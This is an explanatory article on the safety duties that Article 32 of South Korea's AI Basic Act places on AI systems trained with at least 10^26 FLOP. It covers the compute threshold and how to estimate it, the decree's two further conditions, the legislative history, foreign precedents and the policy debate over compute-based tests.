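# Safety duties for the largest AI models under South Korea's AI Basic Act

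## Training compute and the layers of Korean AI law

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a national law that promotes the country's AI industry and sets rules for AI products and services in every sector. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the ministry) administers it. Much of the text deals with promoting the industry through research funding, training data, data centres and start-ups. Articles 31 to 36 set out the duties on companies. Article 32, headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety" in the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), applies only to companies whose AI took an exceptionally large amount of computation to train.

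The AI Basic Act and the AI Framework Act are two English names for the same statute. The Korean word *gibonbeop* literally means "basic act", but the official translation guidelines recommend "framework act", according to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the Korean Act as the first "horizontal" AI law to come fully into force. A horizontal law applies a single body of rules across industries. The European Union adopted its own AI Act earlier but is phasing it in. Park teaches law at Seoul National University, has worked on proposals to amend the Korean Act, and is one of its sharper critics.

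### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a model takes an enormous number of them because the computer adjusts the model slightly after each batch of training data. The total over all of training is the cumulative training compute. In Park's translation, Article 32 covers a system whose "cumulative amount of computation for learning" reaches a standard set in a presidential decree. The decree sets this threshold at 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) and adds two conditions about the system's technology and its risks.

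Several English accounts wrongly give the compute threshold as a rate instead of a total. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a policy paper for the Stimson Center, puts it at 10^26 floating-point operations per second and defines FLOPs in a footnote as a measure of a processor's speed. Eichen's otherwise careful guide for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also has "per second". So does the main text of an unofficial English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its annex gives a plain count, so the translator probably introduced the error. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOPS with a capital S is the usual unit of hardware speed, while FLOPs with a small s is the plural of FLOP.

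The two readings lead to very different laws. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, would do 10^19 operations per second in total. If the threshold is a cumulative total of 10^26 operations, the cluster would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, at full speed, and in about 290 days if only 40% of its capacity went into useful arithmetic. A smaller cluster would take longer, but the same duties would apply once it reached the total. If the threshold is a speed of 10^26 operations per second, meeting it would require ten million clusters of 10,000 chips running at once, and Article 32 would apply to nobody.

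Outsiders rarely see a developer's own count, but they can estimate it. For language models the standard rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active per token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from what happens to each token during training. To process it, the model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4.

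A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters (10^11), trained on 10 trillion tokens (10^13), would use an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 6% of the threshold. To reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens. The developer could also reach it by making both the model and the dataset about four times larger, to roughly 410 billion parameters and 41 trillion tokens.

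The words "active per token" matter because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion total parameters, 100 billion of them active, takes about as much compute to train on the same data as the invented model above. An estimate of training compute based on the total parameter count in a press release can therefore be ten times too high.

The rule is also rough. It omits some of the compute needed to process very long texts, and it fits badly when a model learns from answers it generates itself, since generating a token takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Which of these stages count towards the threshold is a legal question. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists a ministry guideline on which components to include, when to measure, and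 how to calculate.

### Act, decree, notice and guideline

The Act itself contains no number. To find out where it stands under Article 32, a company has to read four kinds of document.

| Layer | Who makes it | Its part in Article 32 | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Creates the safety duties and the duty to report on them | Yes |
| Enforcement decree | The President, on the ministry's draft | Sets the threshold and the two further conditions | Yes |
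| Notice (*gosi*) | Minister of Science and ICT | Sets out how to carry out the duties and file the results | Yes, where the Act delegates the matter to the minister |
| Guideline | The ministry, with its agencies | Explains how to count compute and what evidence to file | No |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), the President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before it and the Act took effect. Because the threshold is set in the decree, the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly, whereas changing the duties requires an amendment to the Act. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a draft amendment to the decree that the ministry published on 21 May 2026 to accompany changes to the Act due to take effect that July. By early August, 안 (2026),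 in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine further bills to amend the Act, all from the previous six weeks.

Notices are the least obvious layer, because their legal force depends on the wording of the article that authorizes them. In September 2025 the ministry published two draft notices, one on the safety duties and one on high-impact AI (AI in listed sensitive fields). Article 32(3) directs the minister to "determine and publicly notify" how companies are to carry out the safety duties and submit their results. Korean courts generally treat a ministerial rule made under such an express delegation as part of the law it completes, as long as the rule stays within the delegation. The notice on high-impact AI has a weaker legal basis, because Article 34(2) lets the minister set the details but only "recommend" that companies comply.

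The five guidelines cover transparency, safety, identifying high-impact AI, the responsibilities that come with high-impact status, and impact assessment. The ministry assigned the drafting to its agencies, giving the safety guideline to the Korean AI Safety Institute. The guidelines are interpretive and not legally binding, and as Park points out, they do not bind the courts. The decree is legally binding, although Eichen describes it in the same terms as the guidelines. In practice, a company will want a good reason to depart from a guideline, because the ministry that published it also investigates and issues corrective orders.

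### Three sets of duties

The Act places three sets of duties on AI companies. The transparency duties in Article 31 apply to generative AI and high-impact AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a product runs on such AI, and must label what generative AI produces. Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and is used in listed fields such as energy supply, medical devices, hiring, loan decisions and transport. Companies must check whether their system qualifies. If it does, they must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, keep a human in charge and keep records, and they must make an effort to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Article 32 sets safety duties for the largest systems, mainly to manage risk and respond to accidents. The Act does not cover AI solely for national defence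 or security.

Korean drafts and guidelines use "high-performance AI" for the systems under Article 32, a term that is easy to confuse with "high-impact AI". Park calls the Article 32 group "frontier AI", and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary for exporters, calls it "large-scale advanced AI". A system belongs to this group, and is a covered system, if it meets the training compute condition and the decree's two other conditions. High-impact status depends on how a system is used, so a small model that scores loan applicants can be high-impact, while a very large general-purpose chatbot may not be.

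One system can fall under several sets of duties at once, as Lee notes of the safety and high-impact rules. Shin & Kim (2026) give the example of a company that develops its own generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening. That company must meet the transparency duties and, if the screening qualifies as high-impact, the high-impact duties as well. If the underlying model's training compute also passed 10^26 FLOP and the model met the other two conditions, Article 32 would apply too. Complying with one set of duties would not by itself satisfy another.

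The full overlap is likely to be rare for now, because the ministry interprets "high-impact" narrowly. Eichen explains that under the ministry's guideline, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority genuinely reviews its output and makes the final decision, although other tests apply in some fields, such as medical devices. According to Park, the ministry believes few current uses qualify other than self-driving cars at the higher levels of automation.

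### Operators, developers and deployers

The Act places duties on "AI business operators". Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists these as corporations, organisations, government agencies and individuals doing business related to the AI industry. Article 2 divides operators into two kinds. A developer (literally "AI development business operator") develops AI and provides it. A deployer (literally "AI utilization business operator") provides products or services using AI that a developer has supplied. A company can be both, like the loan screener above. Someone who only receives an AI product or service is a "user" and has no duties under the Act.

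"Deployer" has different meanings in Korean and EU law. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), neither Korean category corresponds to the EU's "provider" or "deployer". Park shows the difference with a hiring tool. Company A builds the tool, company B resells it, company C uses it to choose staff, and D applies for a job at C. Under EU law, C is the deployer and owes duties that protect D. On the Korean ministry's reading, A is both developer and deployer, B is a deployer, and C is only a user, which A and B must protect. D gets almost no protection apart from the impact assessment.

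The ministry chose this reading to spare ordinary businesses from regulation. Park thinks it fits the text poorly, since a company that uses someone else's AI to hire staff looks much more like an operator "using" AI than a reseller does. The reading rests on a guideline, so a court could side with Park.

A company's role can also change. Under the ministry's rules, as Eichen summarises them, a company is a developer if it builds a system or modifies one in a way that significantly affects its performance. A company that outsources the work may still be the developer if it has enough control over the design. A deployer that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system also becomes a developer and has the obligations of both roles.

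The Act mostly addresses "AI business operators" without saying which kind, and leaves the division of duties to the lower layers of law. The ministry's rules assign transparency duties to deployers and split the high-impact duties between deployers and developers. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported criticism in November 2026 that it was still unclear who had to do what. One of the nine bills that 안 counted would write part of the split into the Act by requiring developers to mark AI output in a form that machines can read, and deployers to mark it in a form that people can recognise.

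Park and Eichen agree that the ministry assigns Article 32's safety duties to the developer. A firm that builds a service on another company's covered system does not take on these duties unless it substantially modifies the system.

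## How a compute test entered the Act, 2023 to December 2024

In February 2023, a subcommittee of the National Assembly approved an early AI bill. The bill did not use training compute to decide which companies it covered, and neither did any major jurisdiction's AI law at the time. According to *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report from two digital rights groups that campaigned against the bill, it followed a principle of "permit first, regulate later" and had no provisions to control the risks of AI. The bill stalled and lapsed with the Assembly's term in May 2024. By then the United States and the European Union had settled on compute thresholds, and California's legislature was debating one.

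### The foreign models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. Companies training a model above that threshold, or planning to, had to tell the federal government about the training, their protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of their safety tests. They did not have to reduce any risks they found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in about 12 days. These thresholds were temporary, and the order required the Commerce Department to set its own and keep them up to date. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before Korea promulgated its Act.

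The EU's negotiators reached a deal on their AI Act in December 2023. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" (unrelated to Korea's "high-impact AI") once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, but it can argue that its model lacks such capabilities. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any Europe-wide risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

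The hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters would pass the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, a tenth of what it would need to pass the American one. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the American one.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than either. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting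 that a test based on size could give the public false confidence when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. California and New York have since passed laws for the largest models. In a February 2025 commentary on the Korean Act, Kang compared the scope of Article 32 to that of SB 1047, although the Korean government had not yet chosen a compute threshold.

The fourth precedent was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. South Korea hosted the summit with the United Kingdom. The commitments are voluntary and contain no compute figure. Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, publish a framework explaining how it would stay below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

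### From Jeong's bill to the committee text

Soon after the new Assembly opened on 30 May 2024, Jeong Jeom-sig of the then-ruling People Power Party filed the earliest Korean bill known to include a compute test. All of the party's lawmakers signed it, and Chang and colleagues describe it as effectively the government's own proposal. The ministry had also steered the content of the previous Assembly's bill.

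By 28 October lawmakers had filed 11 AI bills. Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), a law firm's survey, highlights Jeong's bill for its extra duties on companies that provide generative AI products or services. If the compute used to train the AI exceeded a threshold set by decree, the provider would have to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's lifecycle, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Article 32 of the Act contains the same two duties.

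No other bill had a safety duty of this kind for generative AI, according to a comparison in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024) by four civil society groups (민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터 and 참여연대). The closest was in a bill from the opposition lawmaker Kim Woo-young, which would have required businesses dealing with "high-risk general-purpose foundation models" to report on their training data, safety evaluations and cybersecurity measures.

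The compute test came from the ruling People Power Party, which is a little surprising because The Korea Times (2024) reported in September that the party put industrial promotion first, while the opposition Democratic Party cared more about safety rules. One possible explanation is that a high compute threshold puts very little burden on the domestic industry, because few Korean companies, if any, would reach it. This is a guess, since contemporary accounts do not record why the bill's drafters chose training compute, and Lee & Ko describe the clause without explaining it.

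Three accounts of the later debates don't mention the compute test either, though lawmakers may have discussed it in the subcommittee. The science and ICT committee held a public hearing in late September. Chang and colleagues complain that the committee approved a merged bill after only two subcommittee meetings. Most of the debate was about which body should oversee enforcement and how far regulation should go, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* (2025). Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that judiciary committee members disagreed about the bill's scope, copyright in training data and a new power to investigate companies.

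Korean policy researchers knew the foreign rules, since a 2024 report by 유, 노 and colleagues at the Software Policy & Research Institute in Korea discussed the EU Act, the US order and the Seoul summit. Article 32 uses almost the same phrase as the EU Act, which refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Its duty to manage risks across the AI lifecycle resembles one of the Seoul commitments, which the companies had signed only weeks before Jeong filed the bill. Chang and colleagues also say that the ministry used the summit to press for the previous bill. But "lifecycle" is a common term in risk management, and the drafters could have found it almost anywhere. Borrowing from the EU Act seems more likely, because its phrase is so specific.

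The committee's one important change was to remove the word "generative" from Jeong's clause, which had covered only generative AI. Article 32 instead applies to any "AI system" with enough training compute. The four groups had objected on 31 October that Jeong's clause was too narrow. They argued that a general-purpose model can also make predictions or decisions, so the safety duty should cover general-purpose AI above a certain threshold, and they cited the EU Act and the US order as examples. The committee did not adopt the term "general-purpose", and there is no record of whether the groups' objection prompted the change. Chang and colleagues leave the change out of their list of the final Act's improvements on the government's proposal, and they still criticise the Act for lacking duties specific to general-purpose AI.

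The final text combined 19 bills. Ruling-party members had sponsored five, opposition members twelve, and members of both sides jointly two, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The science and ICT committee approved the combined bill unanimously on 26 November, and the judiciary committee approved it on 17 December, according to the law firm Yulchon. Between those votes, President Yoon declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The Assembly still passed the bill on 26 December, with 260 of 264 lawmakers voting for it.

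### Article 32, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 sets out the duties, which apply to "AI business operators" and to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches the standard in a presidential decree. Compute is the only condition in the statute itself; the decree adds two others.

The first duty is to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle, a term that usually covers design, training, release, use and retirement. If a developer found during testing that its system gives useful help with cyberattacks, it would have to assess how much difference that help makes to an attacker and then reduce the risk, perhaps by retraining the system or restricting access. It would also have to keep checking for risks after release, since users may find abilities that the tests missed.

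The second duty is to build a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents. A company needs people watching for accidents and a procedure for when one happens.

Paragraph 1 refers only to "risks" without saying which ones count, whereas SB 1047 listed critical harms and the EU duties concern "systemic" risks. The article requires a company to reduce risk but, unlike the Seoul commitments, has no stopping point, meaning a level of remaining risk at which the company must withhold a system. Much therefore depends on what the ministry accepts as mitigation.

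Paragraph 2 requires operators to submit the results of carrying out both duties to the Minister of Science and ICT. Article 32 does not require the minister's approval before release, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. A foreign company that must appoint a domestic representative submits them through that representative.

Paragraph 3, the basis for the ministry's notice on the safety duties, gives the ministry considerable discretion over what counts as an adequate risk assessment. It gives the minister no power over the threshold, which belongs in the decree, and does not expressly let the minister decide which operator is responsible.

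Under Article 40, the minister can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. This investigation power drew objections in the judiciary committee, but Chang and colleagues count it among the improvements on the government's proposal. Fines under Article 43 go up to 30 million won (about $20,000). Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) explains that they apply to failing to give users advance notice of AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, or disobeying a corrective order. A company that neglected its safety duties under Article 32 would therefore risk a fine only if it also disobeyed an order to correct the violation.

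### What the text left open

The foreign rules had answers, good or bad, to four questions that the Assembly left for later.

| | US order, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Article 32, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26, plus $100 million in cost | Left to the decree |
| Unit | Model | General-purpose model | Model | AI system |
| Responsible party | Company developing the model, or planning to | Provider of the model | Developer | "AI business operator" |
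| Timing | Continuing reports, including on planned training | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing the model will | Duties begin before training | Not specified |

The Assembly gave the government no range or criteria for choosing the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^24 would have satisfied the statute as well as 10^26 does and covered far more companies.

Using "AI system" as the unit causes more trouble. Developers use training compute to train models, and a system is one or more models together with the software around them. In CSET's translation, Article 2 defines an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions with some degree of autonomy. That definition does not show how to attribute compute to a system. Suppose a company trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and builds a chatbot and a coding assistant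 on it. It might have one covered system or two. If another company's product combines two separate models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is also 1.2 × 10^26, but neither model reaches the threshold alone. Article 2 does not define "cumulative amount of computation" either, so the statute does not settle whether to add the two amounts.

The Act also left unclear who was responsible. The Future of Privacy Forum read its obligations as applying to both developers and deployers. Early summaries of Article 32 differed too. Shin & Kim referred to "providers" of large-scale systems, while Chambers, a legal publisher, referred to operators "using" them. On the broadest reading, a small firm that sells a legal research tool built on someone else's very large model would have to assess and mitigate risks across the model's whole lifecycle, including training it had no part in. The ministry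 later assigned the duties to the developer, but the Assembly had not written that into Article 32.

Article 32 leaves the timing of its duties unclear. The first duty covers a system's whole lifecycle, but the article applies only once training compute has reached the threshold, when most of the training may be over. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cross the decree's threshold halfway through. The article does not make clear whether the developer should start assessing risks before the run, at the halfway point or before release. It also leaves open whether it covers a system trained before the Act took effect. Paragraph 2 has no date for the first submission, no rule on filing again after an update and no deadline for telling the ministry about an accident.

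## The decree sets the threshold at 10^26, September 2025 to January 2026

The National Assembly had left the threshold to the government. On 8 September 2025, the ministry presented the presidential National AI Strategy Committee with a draft enforcement decree that already set it at 10^26 FLOP. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the ministry had set up a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts and held 74 meetings to collect opinions. It planned to open the formal consultation in October and finish by the end of the year.

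Both dates slipped. The consultation ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December, and the President did not sign the decree until 21 January 2026. BSA (2025), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, filed its comments on the last day of the consultation. It complained that companies would have less than a month to adapt to rules the ministry had not yet finished.

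The ministry revised parts of the draft but left the threshold unchanged. In September, the draft allowed operators to label AI output with a mark that only machines can read. By November, it also required operators that chose such a mark to tell people at least once that AI had made the output.

The location of the two other conditions seems to have changed. In September they were in the draft notice on the safety duties, and BSA was still quoting them from there in December. The annex to the Ministry of Science and ICT's November press release links them to Article 23 of the draft decree, but only outlines them as a further test of the technological level and risk of a system over the threshold. Two Korean news reports published after the decree took effect treat all three conditions as settled law. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) places them in the decree, and Newsis's *불 붙는 美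 'AI 개발 감속론'* (2026) attributes them to the Act and the decree together.

The difference matters legally because a notice can settle how companies carry out the safety duties, but not whose systems the duties cover. If an exemption had appeared only in the notice, a company relying on it would have risked a court holding that any system over the threshold was covered. The decree is a firmer basis, though not a perfect one, because Article 32(1) delegates a standard for cumulative training compute and the two added conditions concern something else. Those conditions only narrow the duties, so the companies subject to the duties have little reason to object.

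One entry in Digital Policy Alert, an online database of digital regulation, appears to show that the threshold never became law, but the entry is probably a mistake or refers to some other part of the draft. The database files the decree under several headings, and under one of them it marks the draft's "design requirements", which include the safety duties at 10^26 FLOP, as "rejected" on the day the President signed. A separate entry describes the signed decree as leaving out elements of the earlier drafts. If the threshold were one of those elements, Article 32 would have no standard to apply and would cover nobody. The two Korean reports contradict that reading, and the International Trade Administration tells American exporters to check whether their products involve "large-scale advanced AI".

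### The three conditions

Article 32 covers an AI system only if all of the following are true:

1. Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have a wide and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Only the compute condition has a number. The draft notice's wording, which BSA quotes, makes it clearer how the other two conditions work.

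Under the draft notice, a system meets the technology condition if its operator has built and runs it with the most advanced of the AI technologies "currently" used in AI systems. An unchanged system could therefore meet the condition in 2026 and fail it in 2029 because other systems had begun using more advanced technologies. The condition can release old systems from the duties and exclude new ones that pass 10^26 FLOP only because computing has become cheap. This partly addresses BSA's complaint that any fixed number would soon be out of date.

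"Most advanced technology" could mean several things. If "technology" means architecture, almost every large language model qualifies, because nearly all of them are built on the transformer. If it means training methods, a developer would have to know its competitors' private methods to tell whether its own model qualifies. If it means performance, the condition would cover perhaps a handful of systems at a time, but "technology" is an odd word for performance.

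The risk condition in the draft notice requires a risk of "wide and serious" effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights. The Act uses the same three interests to define high-impact AI, but under the draft notice the effect must be wide as well as serious, and the system does not have to operate in one of the listed fields. An error in a single hospital's diagnostic tool could kill a patient, a serious effect but hard to call a wide one. A general-purpose system that helps thousands of people break into computer networks fits the condition better.

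The draft wording of this condition allows a system's risk to be assessed either with or without its safeguards. If only the risk left after safeguards counts, a developer could train its system to refuse dangerous requests so reliably that the system falls outside Article 32, and the developer would then have no duty to maintain those safeguards. It makes more sense to assess the system as it would be without them.

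### What the English summaries leave out

Many English accounts mention only the compute condition. Cooley describes systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance AI" with safety obligations, and mentions no further test. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology issued draft Enforcement Decree* does the same for the September draft. The omission is partly understandable, since the main text of the ministry's press release also mentions only compute and leaves the other conditions to the annex.

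Other accounts include all the conditions but combine them incorrectly. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the September drafts, first correctly describes a compute threshold together with additional criteria, but later describes the duties as applying to systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Asia Business Daily misreported the compute condition as "a certain level of training data" and presented systems that could endanger people as a separate group.

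These errors change who has to comply. The compute-only version would cover every system above the threshold, however harmless. The either/or version would also let the government cover a small system by designating it. The decree, as ZDNet Korea describes it, covers neither a harmless system of any size nor a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Why 10^26

In its November press release, the ministry gave regulatory trends abroad and advances in AI technology as its reasons for the threshold. The main text cites one foreign figure, the American 10^26. The annex adds the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 in California's 2025 Frontier AI Transparency Act (SB 53).

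The American precedent for the threshold was still weak when the ministry presented its draft on 8 September 2025. The figure came from a Biden order that President Trump had revoked in January and from bills that no governor had signed. Governor Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, on 29 September, so by November the ministry could cite a law.

Foreign practice also does not explain why the ministry picked the higher of the two figures it cited. The closest thing to an explanation is in the press release, where the ministry described a framework with the minimum necessary requirements and a focus on promoting the industry over regulating it. A threshold ten times higher than the EU's fits that approach. The ministry did not connect 10^26 to any dangerous ability that appears at that scale, so the link to danger has to come from the risk condition.

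BSA asked the ministry to drop the compute test, arguing that compute is a poor guide to risk. It also asked for the duties to apply to AI models instead of AI systems, since one model can be used in hundreds of systems. The ministry appears to have rejected both suggestions, because the two Korean reports from autumn 2026 still describe a compute threshold for systems. The question of how to attribute a model's compute to the systems built on it therefore remained unresolved after the consultation.

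### Who decides that a system is covered

The operator first decides whether its own system is in scope. Baker Botts advises companies to check this against the compute and risk criteria, then build their safety programme and file the results. Only the developer can make this assessment with confidence, because it has the training records.

Under the Act, a company unsure whether its AI counts as high-impact can ask the ministry for confirmation. The ministry normally replies within 30 days, with one possible extension of another 30, and an expert committee may advise it. The November annex describes this procedure under the articles on high-impact AI and lists nothing similar for the safety duties. A developer with doubts about Article 32 can presumably ask the ministry informally, but it has no right to an answer by a set date.

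BSA asked for such a procedure, so that companies could submit test results and technical documents showing that a model poses no risk of wide and serious harm, as they can in the EU. Oddly, it described the aim as showing that the model should not count as "high-impact", which is the other category. The request also understates the effect of the risk condition. A developer can already take the view that its system is not dangerous enough to be covered, though it cannot get the ministry to agree in advance.

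The ministry can later investigate under Article 40 if it suspects a breach of the safety duties or receives an outside complaint. The draft decree let officials decline to investigate when they already had enough evidence or when someone had complained for an improper purpose. BSA objected that suspicion alone was too weak a basis for an investigation and wanted inspections to require a court's permission. If the ministry and a company disagree about whether a system is covered, a court makes the final decision.

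If a developer passes 10^26 FLOP but concludes that its system does not meet the risk condition, Article 32 does not require it to tell the ministry about either fact. The ministry would have to learn of the system from the press, a complaint or its own estimate before it could question the developer's judgment. Under the EU's notification rule, the regulator at least knows that the model exists.

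The ministry also cannot bring a system under Article 32 by designating it. On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers filed a bill that, as 안 reports, would let the government designate and manage "high-risk" AI models that may seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors consider the present law's safety management of such models inadequate.

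### Three ways to measure compute

A developer near the compute threshold has to choose how to count its compute. The draft safety guideline offers three methods, which Baker Botts lists as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. The firm gives no formulas, so the example below uses an invented training run to show how engineers generally make such calculations.

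A theoretical estimate uses the 6ND formula. For a model with 300 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 10% below the threshold. The compute for long texts that the formula omits is the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the same passage. For a model of this size, that adds a few per cent when the passages are 8,000 tokens long, but it can add more than half when they are 128,000 tokens long. Developers usually keep such long passages for a short final stage, so the effect on the total is much smaller. The formula also knows nothing about failed or repeated work.

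For a statistical estimate, the developer could use software to count operations during a sample of 1,000 training steps, then multiply the average per step by the total number of steps. If the average is 2 × 10^20 FLOP and the run has 600,000 steps, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The main risk is an unrepresentative sample. Many developers use smaller batches of data early in training, so a sample from the first week could give a total that is far too low. Outsiders can make a rougher statistical estimate by comparing a model with others whose compute they know, but it may well be off by a factor of two or more.

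Hardware logs record what the chips did. The calculation is

C = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful arithmetic. With 35,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, 99 days of running time and 40% utilisation, the total again comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The chip count and the running time are easy to verify from invoices and records. Utilisation is harder. If the real figure were 35% instead of 40%, the total would fall by an eighth. Peak speed can mislead too, because many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, and a developer that takes the wrong peak from the data sheet could be out by a factor of two.

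In this example, the theoretical estimate is below the threshold and the other two are above it, even though all three are calculated correctly. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If a developer does this for the whole model, the computation rises from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The theoretical estimate excludes this repeated work, while the other two methods include it. Article 32 refers only to the cumulative computation for learning, which could mean either.

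A developer this close to the threshold could pick the method that gives the lower number. The guideline is not binding, so the choice would not in itself break the law, but the developer would have to defend it if the ministry asked for the logs. The choice hardly matters far from the threshold, since a run of 10^25 FLOP stays under it on any of the three methods, barring a gross error. In August 2026 the ministry took up the separate question of how to count compute that someone adds later by modifying a finished model.

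### Three invented systems

Suppose a developer uses current methods to train a general-purpose assistant with 400 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The assistant can write and run software, and the developer sells it to millions of people. In the developer's own tests, it finds unknown flaws in programs that hospitals and power companies use. The system exceeds the compute threshold by about 40% and would meet the technology condition on any sensible reading. It also poses the required risk, because an attacker could use the flaws against many people at once. The developer therefore has to comply with Article 32, even if most customers use the assistant to write emails.

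In another hypothetical case, a developer spends 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP training a video model with the newest methods. The only product it builds on the model removes scratches from old films and adds colour for archives. This system meets the compute and technology conditions but not the risk condition, because bad colouring does not endanger life or safety and it is hard to see a wide effect on fundamental rights. Article 32 therefore does not apply, although someone who read only summaries that leave out the other two conditions would conclude that it does.

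The result could change without any further training. Suppose the same model can also generate new footage, and the developer releases it to the public as a tool for making realistic videos of real people. That tool is a new system with the same training compute, but there is a much stronger case that it has a wide effect on fundamental rights. The developer would have to run the test again. If the duties attached to models, as BSA proposed, the developer would probably have had to consider this use from the start, so the proposal would not always have reduced the burden on industry.

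**A compact coding agent.** A small company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, many of them from worked solutions produced by a larger model. Training takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. In tests, the agent finds software flaws about as well as the general-purpose assistant does. Its methods are up to date and it poses a similar danger, but it does not meet the compute condition, so the company has no duties under Article 32. The company may still have transparency or high-impact duties. A general-purpose model trained with this much compute would exceed the EU's threshold.

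## The dispute over training compute as the test, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, soon after the ministry presented its draft decree, a Washington think tank urged the National Assembly to drop the compute test altogether. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* supports much of the Act's national strategy and industrial policy, but it calls compute thresholds a blunt tool that misdirects oversight. (ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.)

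ITIF argues that training compute, which measures the resources a developer used, is a poor guide to what happens once people use the model. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold set for language models could miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Developers can greatly change a finished model's effects with a little extra training. Better chips and algorithms also soon make any fixed threshold out of date.

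ITIF wants the Assembly to remove compute from Article 32 and authorise the Korean AI Safety Institute to test systems after release. The institute would examine AI in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish its findings. ITIF argues that a model can look safe in the laboratory and still behave differently in a hospital or a bank.

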